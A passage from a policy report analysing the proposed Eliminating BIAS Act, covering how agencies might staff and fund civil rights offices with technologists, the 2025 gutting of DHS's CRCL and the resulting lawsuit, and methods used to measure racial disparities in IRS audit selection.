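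The staffing figures are also out of date. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, says the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division has since lost about 75 percent of its attorneys, in an article about a report critical of the Trump administration.

### Four choices for an agency head

An agency with a civil rights office could add technologists to it. The office would already have lawyers who know the statutes, and its old complaints might suggest which programs to examine first. But it would probably also have a backlog, and managers might assign the technologists to that. *Ten-Year Check-Up*, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' review of its own reports from the 1990s, found that staff were often responsible both for complaints from the agency's employees and for civil rights in its outside programs, and that agencies moved resources from one to the other. The Commission recommended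 separate staff and budgets.

An agency could protect its algorithm work in the same way, with a separate team and budget inside the existing office. This seems better than building a second office, which would need its own lawyers and have to establish credibility with program managers. A new office makes more sense where the agency has no civil rights office, or has only a unit that handles its employees' job complaints, though an agency might argue that such a unit already qualifies.

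The agency head must also decide who supervises the office. Placing it under the general counsel, the agency's chief lawyer, could help because program managers are used to waiting for a lawyer's approval and may speak more freely if the conversation is confidential. But the general counsel also defends the agency when people sue it. A memo showing that an algorithm rejects twice as many disabled applicants would help the civil rights office, but the general counsel may prefer that nobody write it because it could hurt the agency in court.

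The Commission's experience suggests that a civil rights office should report directly to the head of its agency. *Ten-Year Check-Up* found that civil rights staff often could not do so, and that an office's position in the agency often made it harder to get money and influence programs. Reporting to the agency head may not be enough, however. The head of Homeland Security's civil rights office reported to the Secretary, and the Center for American Progress (2019), a liberal think tank, noted that Congress had made protecting civil rights part of the department's core mission, but still thought the office needed its own legal counsel, a clearer role in making policy, firm deadlines for the department to answer its recommendations, and power to subpoena outside parties. The deadlines would be the easiest to copy. An agency head could require managers to answer the office's findings within,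 say, 60 days, so that they could not simply ignore them.

If the office reviews an algorithm before the agency deploys it, changes are easier to make and nobody has yet lost a benefit. But a system can behave differently once staff begin to rely on it, and advance review takes a great deal of labor. Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact uses for 2025. If its office had three technologists and each could review one system a month, reviewing them all would take six years, by which time the department would have replaced many of the systems.

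Investigating a system after launch lets the office study its actual decisions about people. But as the fraud example showed, complaints are unlikely to lead the office to the algorithms it should investigate. A small office would probably do best to review a few of the riskiest systems before launch and periodically check the results of others, using the agency's records instead of waiting for complaints. This would fit the Commission's advice to combine complaint work with reviews the office starts itself.

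The last choice is whether each agency should have its own technologists or share them with other agencies. Staff who stay in one agency learn how its programs work and which records to trust. But a small agency may not have enough work for a full-time specialist, and a lone specialist has nobody to check her analysis. The government has shared technologists before. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program placed senior people in agencies for a year as advisers, and the U.S. Digital Corps placed junior ones for two years, after which they moved into permanent federal jobs. The U.S. Digital Service, a White House unit, had more than 200 technologists and support staff in 2024.

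A single order can also end a shared team's work at every agency it serves. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reported that in early 2025 the Trump administration shut 18F, a digital consulting office that served other agencies, and turned the U.S. Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service. The bill also requires each office to be one that "employs" technologists, so an agency that only borrowed them from a central pool might not comply. Permanent staff are the better choice for large departments, but a shared team would suit small agencies better. Congress could allow for one by adding a sentence to the bill.

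### Finding the technologists

The bill requires agencies to employ people who can identify discriminatory algorithms but gives agencies no new means of attracting them, and recent experience suggests that recruiting them would be hard. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that endorses the bill, therefore overstates its effect when it says, in the announcement from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, that the bill "ensures federal agencies have the expertise" to identify such algorithms.

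President Biden began a national AI hiring drive in October 2023. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people for "AI and AI-enabling" roles, and special technology programs had brought in another 22. Agencies outside the Defense Department planned to hire over 500 more by September 2025 but told the AI and Tech Talent Task Force they needed over 350 beyond that. OPM (2024), the government's personnel office, reported that agencies hired more than 250 AI practitioners in the drive's first year.

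Only some of these people could have tested an algorithm for bias. The task force defined AI-enabling roles to include recruiters, program managers and lawyers as well as data scientists. The definition also covered civil rights professionals who would work on algorithmic bias, but the task force broke down its hiring figures by recruitment route, not by role, so it is unclear how many of these professionals agencies hired.

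In the month after the hiring drive began, applications for AI jobs in the special programs rose by an average of 288 percent. OPM also let agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for some technical jobs, and about 30 percent of the AI job announcements used this option. Pay was a harder problem. The task force conceded that for technical roles "government cannot match private sector compensation." OPM had asked Congress to raise the limits on special salary rates, on pay for posts that need extremely high expertise, and on student loan repayments. The Eliminating BIAS Act contains none of these changes, so its offices would have to recruit under whatever limits applied at the time.

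Much of the drive's progress was soon undone. In February 2025 Lawfare, a legal affairs site, described that progress as in jeopardy. Former officials said most of the 200 or more experts had gone by April, Bennett reported in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (2025).

The losses then spread far beyond AI specialists. Between 20 January and 31 December 2025, 19,519 technology, data and telecommunications employees left the government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). New hires replaced few of them, leaving a net loss of 17,228. About 450 of those who left were laid off. Many others retired, resigned or accepted the administration's deferred resignation offer. Officials stress that most people chose to go, but many former employees dispute this, saying that managers had threatened them with layoffs or that their workplaces had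 become toxic.

The administration is now recruiting again through its U.S. Tech Force, which aims to hire 1,000 early-career technologists and had received 6,000 applications by February 2026. Some of the applicants could probably learn to audit algorithms, but the program is a poor source of staff for a civil rights office. Recruits serve two-year terms, and the bill requires a report every two years, so a recruit might leave after working on just one. A newcomer on a temporary contract is also badly placed to tell a senior official that his program discriminates. The earlier layoffs may still deter more experienced candidates, as the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, has warned.

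The bill could help agencies hire technologists when federal hiring is restricted. The administration restricted civilian hiring in January 2025 but allowed exemptions, including where a limit on hiring would conflict with the law, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Agency Workforce Changes*. If similar restrictions applied, an agency with no technologists in its civil rights office could plausibly claim that exemption, since the bill would require it to employ some. The argument would be much weaker once the office had two or three.

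### What the offices might cost

The bill authorizes "such sums as may be necessary," with no upper limit or end date, so Congress could fund the offices at any level for any length of time, or not at all. Without that funding, an agency would still have to comply, probably by paying the technologists from its ordinary budget and cutting other spending. The money is authorized for the agency rather than the office, so the agency head would control it.

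The bill seems to have no published cost estimate. The Congressional Budget Office normally produces one after a full committee approves a bill, and LegiScan shows this one still in committee.

The table illustrates roughly what staffing the offices might cost, using invented staffing levels. Brookings counted 41 agencies that reported AI uses in 2025, of which 13 were large, 17 midsize and 11 small. The cost per post is based on the U.S. Department of Justice's fiscal 2021 request of $157.3 million for 623 positions in its Civil Rights Division, or about $253,000 each, including expenses other than salaries. The table uses $300,000 to allow for later pay rises.

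| Illustration | Posts | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One technologist at every agency | 41 | $12 million |
| Six at each large agency, three at each midsize one, one at each small one | 140 | $42 million |
| A new 12-person office at every agency | 492 | $148 million |

The true number of covered agencies could be well above 41, because that count leaves out intelligence agencies and regulators with no AI of their own. It would be higher still if bureaus such as ICE each needed an office. But many agencies already have investigators and lawyers, so few would have to build a 12-person office from scratch. The middle line is therefore a reasonable guess for an agency-by-agency effort that Congress took seriously.

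The offices would cost $42 million, less than the $70 million that President Biden requested in his 2025 budget to promote responsible AI at agencies and establish Chief AI Officers. Recruitment looks harder than funding, because the 140 posts equal more than half the number of AI practitioners the whole government hired in the first year of a hiring drive backed by the president.

### Whether Chief AI Officers already do this job

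Opponents could object that the bill duplicates existing work. Memo M-25-21 already requires agencies to have Chief AI Officers and to conduct tests, impact assessments and independent reviews of high-impact systems. A civil rights office would ask the same managers for the same documents. The civil rights office and the Chief AI Officer's staff might also each assume that the other had checked for bias. If agencies can hire only a few good technologists, dividing them between two offices could leave both without enough expertise.

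The sponsors' best reply is that Chief AI Officers and civil rights offices have different incentives. The task force says Chief AI Officers are charged with "envisioning how AI can be used responsibly to improve public services." An official whose success depends partly on getting systems into use has a reason to accept a doubtful assessment. A civil rights office doesn't have that reason, though it may object to useful systems because nobody will blame it for the delay.

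An office required by law would also survive the memo's withdrawal, and it could examine disparities that are harmful but lawful.

None of this resolves the concern that technologists are scarce. An agency could reduce duplicated work by making its civil rights office the independent reviewer that the memo already requires. The Chief AI Officer's staff would test a system and write the assessment, and the civil rights technologists would check that work instead of repeating it. The bill would allow this arrangement but not require it.

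The objection about duplicated work is more persuasive for some agencies than for others. The Labor Department has only one high-impact use of AI, so a second team of technologists would have little to add. But at a lending regulator that uses no AI itself, a civil rights office that examined lenders' software would not be repeating the Chief AI Officer's work.

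## Keeping the office open

If the Eliminating BIAS Act became law, only Congress could repeal its requirement for civil rights offices, but a hostile administration could still lay off most of their staff. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security laid off nearly the whole staff of a civil rights office that Congress had required for more than 20 years. The statute is still in force and the office still exists, but by December 2025 it had hired only two full-time employees.

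### The office before 2025

When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it required an Officer for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, whom the president appoints. Coogle, Netter and colleagues, who represent three groups suing the department, trace the growth of the officer's duties in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The 2002 law required the officer to review allegations of abuse and racial profiling by the department's employees. A 2004 law added duties to investigate complaints and oversee compliance with the Constitution and civil rights statutes, and a 2007 law required periodic reviews of the department's policies. The officer must also report to Congress every year and tell the public about the office's work.

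None of these laws set a size for the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties (CRCL). The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported that it had 95 employees around 2018. By fiscal 2023 it had 144 employees and a budget of $46 million, about 0.05 percent of the department's, according to *Denouncing Into the Void* (Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan, 2026), a report by two groups that monitor human rights at the U.S.-Mexico border.

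CRCL could recommend changes but not order them, and it investigated only a minority of complaints. It usually entered the others in a database that staff could search for patterns. One of the two groups behind the report, the Kino Border Initiative, submitted 72 complaints between 2020 and 2022. CRCL put 28 in the database and stopped communicating about another 28. Even so, the office gave the rest of the department 653 recommendations, informal resolutions and pieces of advice in fiscal 2023. Margo Schlanger, who once ran CRCL, credits it with improving policies against sexual abuse in immigration detention.

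The office's best-documented work on algorithms concerned face recognition. After reports that ICE had run face recognition searches on millions of Maryland drivers, CRCL investigated and ICE agreed to new oversight, according to ProPublica. This kind of investigation is close to what the sponsors of the BIAS Act want. The drivers had no way of knowing about the searches, but an office inside the department could request the records and negotiate a change.

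### How the department emptied it

Managers had narrowed CRCL's work before the layoffs. Eight former officials told ProPublica that the department put an eight-person team on racial equity on leave, deleted dozens of investigative memos from its website and cut the travel budget for checking detention centers to $1. Leaders also told staff to stop opening investigations based on news reports and to open them only in response to complaints from the public. That rule alone would have hampered work on algorithms, which seldom prompt complaints.

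On 6 March 2025 the department asked OPM, the personnel office, to approve a "100% RIF" of CRCL and two smaller offices, which handled complaints about immigration services and detention. A RIF, or reduction in force, is the formal procedure for abolishing federal posts. The department argued that the offices' functions "do not advance the national security mission of DHS." OPM agreed the next day. On 17 March officials sent the plan to Secretary Kristi Noem with a list of each office's legal duties, including CRCL's duty to investigate complaints. She approved the plan on 20 March.

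The department sent out the layoff notices a day later, announcing the "dissolution" of each office and the abolition of 309 posts, 147 of them at CRCL. The jobs were due to end on 23 May. Federal rules normally keep employees at work until their last day, but the department put everyone on leave immediately. It also forbade them to set automatic email replies, so people with open cases heard nothing.

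ProPublica reported that about 600 investigations were frozen. Isacson and colleagues, citing court filings and whistleblowers' disclosures, write that CRCL was investigating about 550 of its 778 pending complaints. Some complaints alleged that immigration officers chose targets by race, ethnicity or language. ICE deployed its face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, on 20 May, while the employees who might have questioned it were on leave.

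### The department's reasons

The department's spokesperson said the offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles" and often acted as "internal adversaries that slow down operations." Schlanger replied that Congress had created CRCL precisely to slow down operations that threatened civil rights.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) denied that the offices were closing and described the layoffs as "refocusing the Offices on their core statutory duties." A presidential order had told agencies to focus layoffs on functions that no law required. The memorandum argued that CRCL had been doing optional work that sometimes duplicated the work of others, such as the department's inspector general. It added that no statute requires CRCL to resolve every complaint or sets a deadline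 for doing so. CRCL had opened investigations into only 25 percent of the 3,104 allegations it received in fiscal 2023.

The argument about duplication has some merit. Isacson and colleagues, who want the staff back, also describe the department's oversight bodies as fragmented, with overlapping powers. But the timing of the department's legal analysis weakens the claim that it was only cutting optional work. The department asked Ronald Sartini, the official who now runs much of CRCL, to analyze the offices' legal duties only after Noem had approved the layoffs. He concluded that all three offices had been performing legally required functions.

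### Open by order of a judge

Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, the Southern Border Communities Coalition and the Urban Justice Center sued the Department of Homeland Security on 24 April 2025. On 23 May, the day the layoffs were due to take effect, Judge Ana Reyes denied their request for a temporary order to stop them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. But she told the department to announce publicly that it was not abolishing the offices, and it posted notices on their webpages that evening. Public Citizen's *DHS Reverses Decision to Abolish Three Key Civil Rights Offices*, a press release from a group representing the plaintiffs, called this a reversal, though the notices did not bring back any staff.

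Sartini told the court in May that CRCL would have 23 employees plus contractors, and that he could fill the posts by the end of June. Nobody started until 11 August, and CRCL had hired only two full-time employees by 5 December. Sartini blamed part of the delay on security checks, because the staff who did them were busy vetting new ICE agents. The acting head of CRCL, Troup Hemenway, kept his other full-time job in the department. He testified that he had stopped at two investigators because the administration's proposed budget, which Congress had not enacted, would pay for only four full-time employees.

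The table compares CRCL's work before and after the layoffs. Most of its figures come from court filings by the plaintiffs' lawyers, who drew them largely from the department's testimony and records.

| Measure | Before the layoffs | After the layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Government employees | 147 posts in the layoff plan | 2 full-time hires by December 2025 |
| Share of complaints investigated | 25% of 3,104 in fiscal 2023 | 4.2% of 5,989 from 21 March to 12 December 2025 |
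| Complaints closed | 310 from 20 January to 21 March 2025 | 1 from 21 March to 13 August 2025 |
| Recommendations | 653, including informal advice, in fiscal 2023 | No formal recommendation memos by February 2026 |
| Latest annual report | 129 pages | 17 pages |

The staffing row leaves out contractors, who did the work of 25 to 30 full-time employees in December. Isacson and colleagues include them and put the cut at 80 percent. That figure probably understates the loss, because the 147 posts were all government jobs and CRCL also used contractors before the layoffs.

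The office now takes complaints only in English and only through a web form, and it does not open an investigation if the person concerned has left ICE custody. It sent 371 complaints to other parts of the department, which no longer have to report their findings to CRCL. It upheld none of the disability discrimination complaints it decided after the layoffs. Lawyers from the general counsel's office wrote most of its 177 decisions on job-discrimination complaints from department employees.

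### The arguments for summary judgment

In early 2026 both sides asked Reyes for summary judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial. The plaintiffs challenge only the dissolution of 21 March 2025. They rely most directly on a statute that lets the secretary reorganize the department but forbids her from abolishing any body or function required by law. They also argue that the decision was arbitrary, because officials removed everyone without a plan for the required work, and that it violated the separation of powers.

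Coogle, Netter and colleagues (2026) summarize the department's arguments in order to rebut them in *Combined Reply in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The department says it carried out a layoff followed by a "realignment," under the laws on reductions in force and not under its power to reorganize. It argues that the plaintiffs' claims about complaints are moot because the offices are working again. It also says it has discretion over staffing levels, how many complaints to review and how quickly to review them. It questions whether the plaintiffs suffered any injury that a court can remedy, and says that disputes over federal jobs belong before a special board. It warns that an injunction would turn the judge into a "micromanager."

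The plaintiffs' account of what happened in March 2025 is more convincing. The memos and notices from that month describe eliminating the offices and mention no new posts. The department has a stronger argument about the remedy. A judge can tell an agency not to abolish an office, but if the statute sets no number of staff or investigations, she has little basis for deciding how much work is enough. The plaintiffs' proposed injunction partly addresses this problem by naming concrete steps, such as accepting complaints in several languages.

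As of 30 June 2026, Public Citizen's history of the case, now called *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*, listed no ruling on these motions.

### What happened to the money

Even after a victory in court, Congress would still decide the size of the office, and it has since cut the office's budget. A compromise bill in January 2026 reduced CRCL's yearly funding from $42.9 million to $10 million, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill would formalize Trump cuts to oversight offices* (2026). By then, officials were planning for roughly 20 staff.

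Representative Mark Amodei, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on the department's budget, defended the office's smaller size. He said the office had grown from a relatively small unit into a $43 million organization that did far more than the law authorized. A person familiar with the bill told Roll Call it was a compromise that would force the administration to spend more on offices that were then "inherently dormant" (*Spending bill would solidify Trump cuts in DHS oversight*, 2026).

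Congress later enacted the department's 2026 spending law. House Appropriations Committee Democrats say a fiscal 2027 bill would cut another $5 million from CRCL, bringing the total cut since President Trump took office to nearly $38 million. Those figures imply that CRCL got about $10 million for 2026 and would get about $5 million for 2027. Congress has therefore kept CRCL's legal duties while funding a fraction of the staff who used to perform them.

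### Losses at other agencies

The Social Security Administration closed its Office of Civil Rights and Equal Opportunity in February 2025 and said other parts of the agency would take over the office's legal responsibilities. Other agencies have kept their offices open with far fewer staff. Human Rights Watch (2026) examined four agencies using court filings, agency records and interviews with more than 40 people.

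The Department of Education moved to lay off nearly half the staff of its civil rights office in one day and closed seven of the office's 12 regional offices. The civil rights office appears not to have resolved any racial harassment cases in 2025. On 16 June 2026 the department announced that it would transfer civil rights investigation and enforcement to the Justice Department. By then, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost about 75 percent of its attorneys. The BIAS Act would also require the division to run the interagency working group.

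The fair housing office at the Department of Housing and Urban Development shrank sharply, and the department closed at least 115 complaints without deciding whether discrimination had occurred. Staffing at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission fell to its lowest level in more than 40 years.

Human Rights Watch asked all four agencies for comment, and its summary quotes only the Civil Rights Division's reply. The division promised to act against all unlawful discrimination and said it would "no longer pretend federal civil rights laws protect only certain Americans." On this view, the administration is redirecting enforcement rather than abandoning it. A change of priorities could explain why the division dropped some cases and took up others, but not why the housing department closed complaints without findings or how a much smaller staff could handle the same number of people seeking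 help.

### What the bill lacks

The Eliminating BIAS Act would give its offices less legal protection than CRCL had in March 2025. CRCL had a presidentially appointed head, a list of duties, yearly reports and a law against abolishing it. The bill does not mention a director, restrict layoffs or prevent an agency from transferring an office's work. Each office would only have to join the working group and report every two years. Judging by CRCL's 17-page report, the reporting could take little effort.

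The bill is stronger in one respect, because it requires each office to employ technologists. An agency therefore could not lawfully dismiss all of them, though it might keep as few as two.

A staffing minimum that outsiders can enforce in court looks like the most useful protection Congress could add, because it would answer the Department of Homeland Security's claim that staffing is discretionary. A judge can also count employees more easily than decide how many algorithms an office should examine. The bill could require, for example, ten full-time employees at a large agency, including four technologists, and fewer at a small one. It should also bar any reduction in force that would take an office below its minimum, since the department argued that the law on layoffs allowed what the law on reorganization forbade.

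The minimum should also count only staff who work on the agency's programs. Sartini said in court that his main duties at CRCL now concern job-discrimination complaints from the department's own employees, and an office could meet the minimum entirely with people doing that work. Opponents could fairly object that a fixed number constrains an elected administration and may outlast the need for it. A low minimum would answer much of this objection but would also provide less protection.

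A staffing minimum needs someone to enforce it. The lawsuit over CRCL seems to have pushed the Department of Homeland Security to act even without a final ruling. Coogle and colleagues point out that the department named acting heads for two of the offices the day before a hearing, advertised jobs on the day a status report was due, and brought in CRCL's two new employees two days before it had to answer the plaintiffs' written questions. If the bill expressly allowed people to sue over an understaffed office, they could avoid some of the arguments about whether they had chosen the right kind of claim. The Constitution would still require them to show that the shortage had injured them. That would be hard for people who don't know that an algorithm has scored them, so most cases would probably come from groups that file complaints for others. Such cases are also slow, and the groups suing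 the department had waited 14 months by the end of June 2026.

Conditions on spending could work faster. According to Roll Call, Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, pointed to restrictions in the January 2026 bill on the secretary's power to move money away from the oversight offices. But protecting the money does not ensure that posts are filled. CRCL hired two people while stopgap laws held the department's funding at 2024 levels. A stronger condition would bar an agency from buying new high-impact AI until its civil rights office had the required staff, which would give officials who want the software a reason to hire. A vacancy elsewhere in the agency could then delay a useful medical tool, so the condition would need an exception for urgent cases. If the condition were part of a yearly spending law, its supporters would have to get it passed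 again every year.

Protecting the director from removal would probably achieve less. The Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to stop presidents from dismissing senior executive officials, notably in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), so the protection might not survive a challenge. It also would not have saved CRCL's staff, because the department abolished their posts directly, and a director without staff could do little except write to Congress. Congress could more safely require the agency to give written reasons for removing a director or cutting staff before the change takes effect.

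Inspectors general could check each year whether an office had its required staff, had access to the agency's data and was doing its own work. Homeland Security's inspector general has about 700 employees, far more than CRCL ever had, and already sees CRCL's complaints first. An audit would give Congress and any plaintiffs reliable facts much sooner than a lawsuit could. But an inspector general can only recommend changes, and is also vulnerable to dismissal and budget cuts. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. The 2027 bill would cut the budget of Homeland Security's inspector general by more than $30 million, according to House Democrats.

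These protections would keep people in their posts but could not make an agency's leaders listen to them. Scott Shuchart, who worked at CRCL and later at ICE, told Roll Call he was not sure a fully staffed office would change how immigration officers behave while top officials are telling them to disregard accountability.

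## Testing whether an algorithm treats groups unequally

The Eliminating BIAS Act doesn't specify how a civil rights office's technologists should look for discrimination. They would first need to know, or estimate, which group each person belongs to. Then they would compare how the system affects each group and work out what causes any difference. Researchers and auditors have done this for two federal systems: the software that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to choose tax returns for audit, and PATTERN, which federal prisons use to predict whether prisoners will reoffend after release.

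### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so it can't simply count how many Black taxpayers it audits. Asking taxpayers their race might not help much. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, said in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* that response rates plummeted at some agencies that made the question voluntary.

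Ho and seven colleagues estimated race instead in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025). They examined about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year, including about 780,000 that the IRS audited. Most of the team worked at universities, but one member worked at the IRS and another at the Treasury. The IRS also gave the team confidential information about how it selects returns for audit.

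For each return, the team used the main filer's first name, surname and neighborhood to calculate the probability that the filer was Black. Mortgage applications showed how common each first name was among different races, and Census Bureau data showed the same for surnames and for neighborhoods of roughly 600 to 3,000 people.

This example uses invented figures to show how the clues combine. Suppose that 12 percent of taxpayers are Black, and that Black taxpayers are three times as likely as others to have a certain first name, twice as likely to have a certain surname, and five times as likely to live in a certain neighborhood. The starting odds that a taxpayer is Black are 12 to 88. Multiplying them by three, two and five gives odds of about 4 to 1, so a taxpayer with all three traits has about an 80 percent chance of being Black.

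The multiplication assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race. That is probably false because, for one thing, relatives often share a surname and live near each other. Elzayn and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using addresses alone, which avoids the assumption, and got similar results.

### Bounding the error

A wrong guess about one taxpayer matters little, because the team only wanted the average audit rate for each group. Errors that follow a pattern are more serious, so the team used two methods that were likely to err in opposite directions. The true gap would then lie between the two estimates.

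The weighted method counts someone with an 80 percent probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. It understates the gap in audit rates if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability. Marriage could cause this because Black Americans marry at lower rates, unmarried parents may face more audits, and a name and address don't fully reveal who is married.

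The straight-line method plots audit rates against the estimated probabilities, fits a line, and compares the line's height at 0 and 100 percent. It overstates the gap if names and neighborhoods predict audits for reasons other than race. For example, some research links distinctively Black names to lower incomes, and the IRS audits some low-income groups heavily.

The size of each error has a formula. Let D be the true gap, Y whether the IRS audited a return, B whether the filer is Black, and b the estimated probability:

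Weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

Straight-line estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

E is an average, and Var measures how spread out a quantity is. Cov (covariance) is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and the vertical bar means "among people with the same value of what follows." If both covariances are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the straight-line estimate is too high.

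To check, Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include voters' self-reported race. Both covariances were positive, and records from six other states gave similar results. The upper bound is less certain for taxpayers who did not claim the tax credit described below, because the team couldn't establish the sign of one covariance for them.

Other agencies could adapt these methods to their own records. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), for instance, applies a related approach to the tax deduction for mortgage interest.

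### Which audits produced the gap

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the weighted estimate, it audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. On the straight-line estimate, the gap is 1.34 points.

Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so the IRS pays out whatever exceeds the tax a person owes. Black taxpayers claim it more often than others, and the IRS audited claimants more than four times as often as non-claimants. Together, these two facts explain about a fifth of the gap. Another 70 to 73 percent arose because the IRS audited 3.00 percent of Black claimants and 1.04 percent of other claimants. Other ways of dividing up the gap put that share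 between 32 and 83 percent.

Nearly all of the gap came from audits by mail. The IRS chose Black and non-Black taxpayers for in-person audits at roughly similar rates. Mail audits are cheap for the agency but can be hard on poor families. In about two-thirds of EITC audits, the IRS withholds the refund until the audit ends, and someone who doesn't reply typically loses the credit. The gap was especially large among unmarried men who claimed dependents. In that group, the IRS audited Black men at a rate more than 4 percentage points higher than non-Black men.

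An automated program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited. It uses information such as birth and custody records to check whether a child qualifies someone for a credit. Race isn't one of its inputs, so deliberate discrimination is an unlikely explanation.

### Changing what the software predicts

The team found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so larger underpayments could not fully explain the difference in audit rates.

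That comparison depended on audits the IRS had chosen at random. Ordinary audits reveal errors only in returns the IRS already suspected, the same flaw that skewed the benefits agency's fraud files in the earlier example. But the IRS also audits a small random sample each year to measure how well people comply. The team pooled nearly 72,000 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and used them to simulate different ways of choosing EITC returns to audit.

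The IRS uses the Dependent Database to find people who claim credits they don't qualify for. Total unpaid tax is a broader target that also includes tax on income that people hide. The table shows the share of each group that the IRS would audit under each target if the total number of audits stayed the same. "Known" means the simulation used the true errors, which no agency could know in advance. "Predicted" means it used a model trained on much the same information the IRS has.

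| How the IRS selects EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest credit errors, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest credit errors, known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest total underpayment, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest total underpayment, known | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the algorithm's target reversed the gap. Black claimants more often claimed a child who didn't qualify, partly, it seems, because the rules don't work well for unmarried couples. For example, an unmarried partner may be unable to claim a child he helps support. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

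The IRS would also find more money with the new target. Returns chosen by predicted total underpayment had an average error of $10,164, compared with $5,952 for those chosen by predicted credit errors. The audits would cost nearly ten times as much, although the extra tax found would be much larger than the extra cost. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, while other EITC audits cost about $23. With its present staff, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer returns.

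The choice of target explains only part of the gap. If the IRS had known every credit error in advance, the gap among claimants would have been 1.08 points, but the actual gap was 1.96. Some of the rest may come from poor predictions. Birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack the father's details, which makes it harder to confirm that he is the parent. Elzayn and colleagues could publish only suggestive evidence on this point because the IRS keeps its selection model confidential.

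The choice of target seems to affect disparities by income as well as by race. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the IRS audited the lowest earners as often as the highest earners, even though underreporting rises with income.

### What the IRS has done since

The researchers released a first version of their study in January 2023, and the IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity that May. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that the IRS put a new scoring model into the Dependent Database in 2024 and planned two trials of machine learning. One trial began in August 2024 and follows up the researchers' finding about business income by looking for false business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or similar credits. The other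 would test a replacement for the Dependent Database's rules. The IRS expected to start it in fiscal 2025 and have results about a year later.

The IRS also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing details about parents, but many fathers' details are still missing. By September 2024, the IRS was testing whether healthcare tax forms could supply more of them, according to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024).

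The biggest change was in the number of audits. The division that handles most EITC audits started 183,607 in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal 2024, a fall of 53 percent. This doesn't show that selection became fairer. If the IRS had cut audits by 53 percent for every group in 2014, it would have audited 1.41 percent of Black claimants and 0.49 percent of others. The gap in percentage points would have halved, but Black claimants would still have been nearly three times as likely as others to be audited.

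TIGTA criticized the IRS for not setting a measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. It had already done a preliminary analysis of the new scoring model's racial effects but said it was too early to report the findings.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in *Tax Enforcement* (2024) that the IRS tries to minimize audits that don't change a person's tax. But if someone doesn't answer the IRS's letters, the agency disallows the claim and counts the audit as a success. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. Because the agency uses past results to plan future audits, it may keep selecting people who don't answer their mail instead of people who broke the rules. GAO also found that some risk scores varied by sex and dated from 2001. It made six recommendations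 and listed all of them as open, with progress notes from January 2025.

The IRS doesn't seem to have published results from either trial, so outsiders can't tell whether the racial gap has narrowed. The agency also has fewer people to measure it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the research group that estimates taxpayers' race lost 63 employees who had worked at least part-time on AI. The number of AI uses in the agency's internal inventory rose from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, and 65 of those were exempt from public reporting. Money (2026) reported that the IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff and plans to rely more on AI to find unpaid tax.

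### What a PATTERN score decides

PATTERN stands for Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to develop such a tool and review it every year, including for racial and ethnic neutrality. Prison staff score prisoners on 15 factors, including age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programs. Separate versions for men and women each produce a general score, which predicts any arrest or return to federal prison within three years (apart from minor traffic offenses), and a violence score, which predicts an arrest for a violent act. The totals place each prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk.

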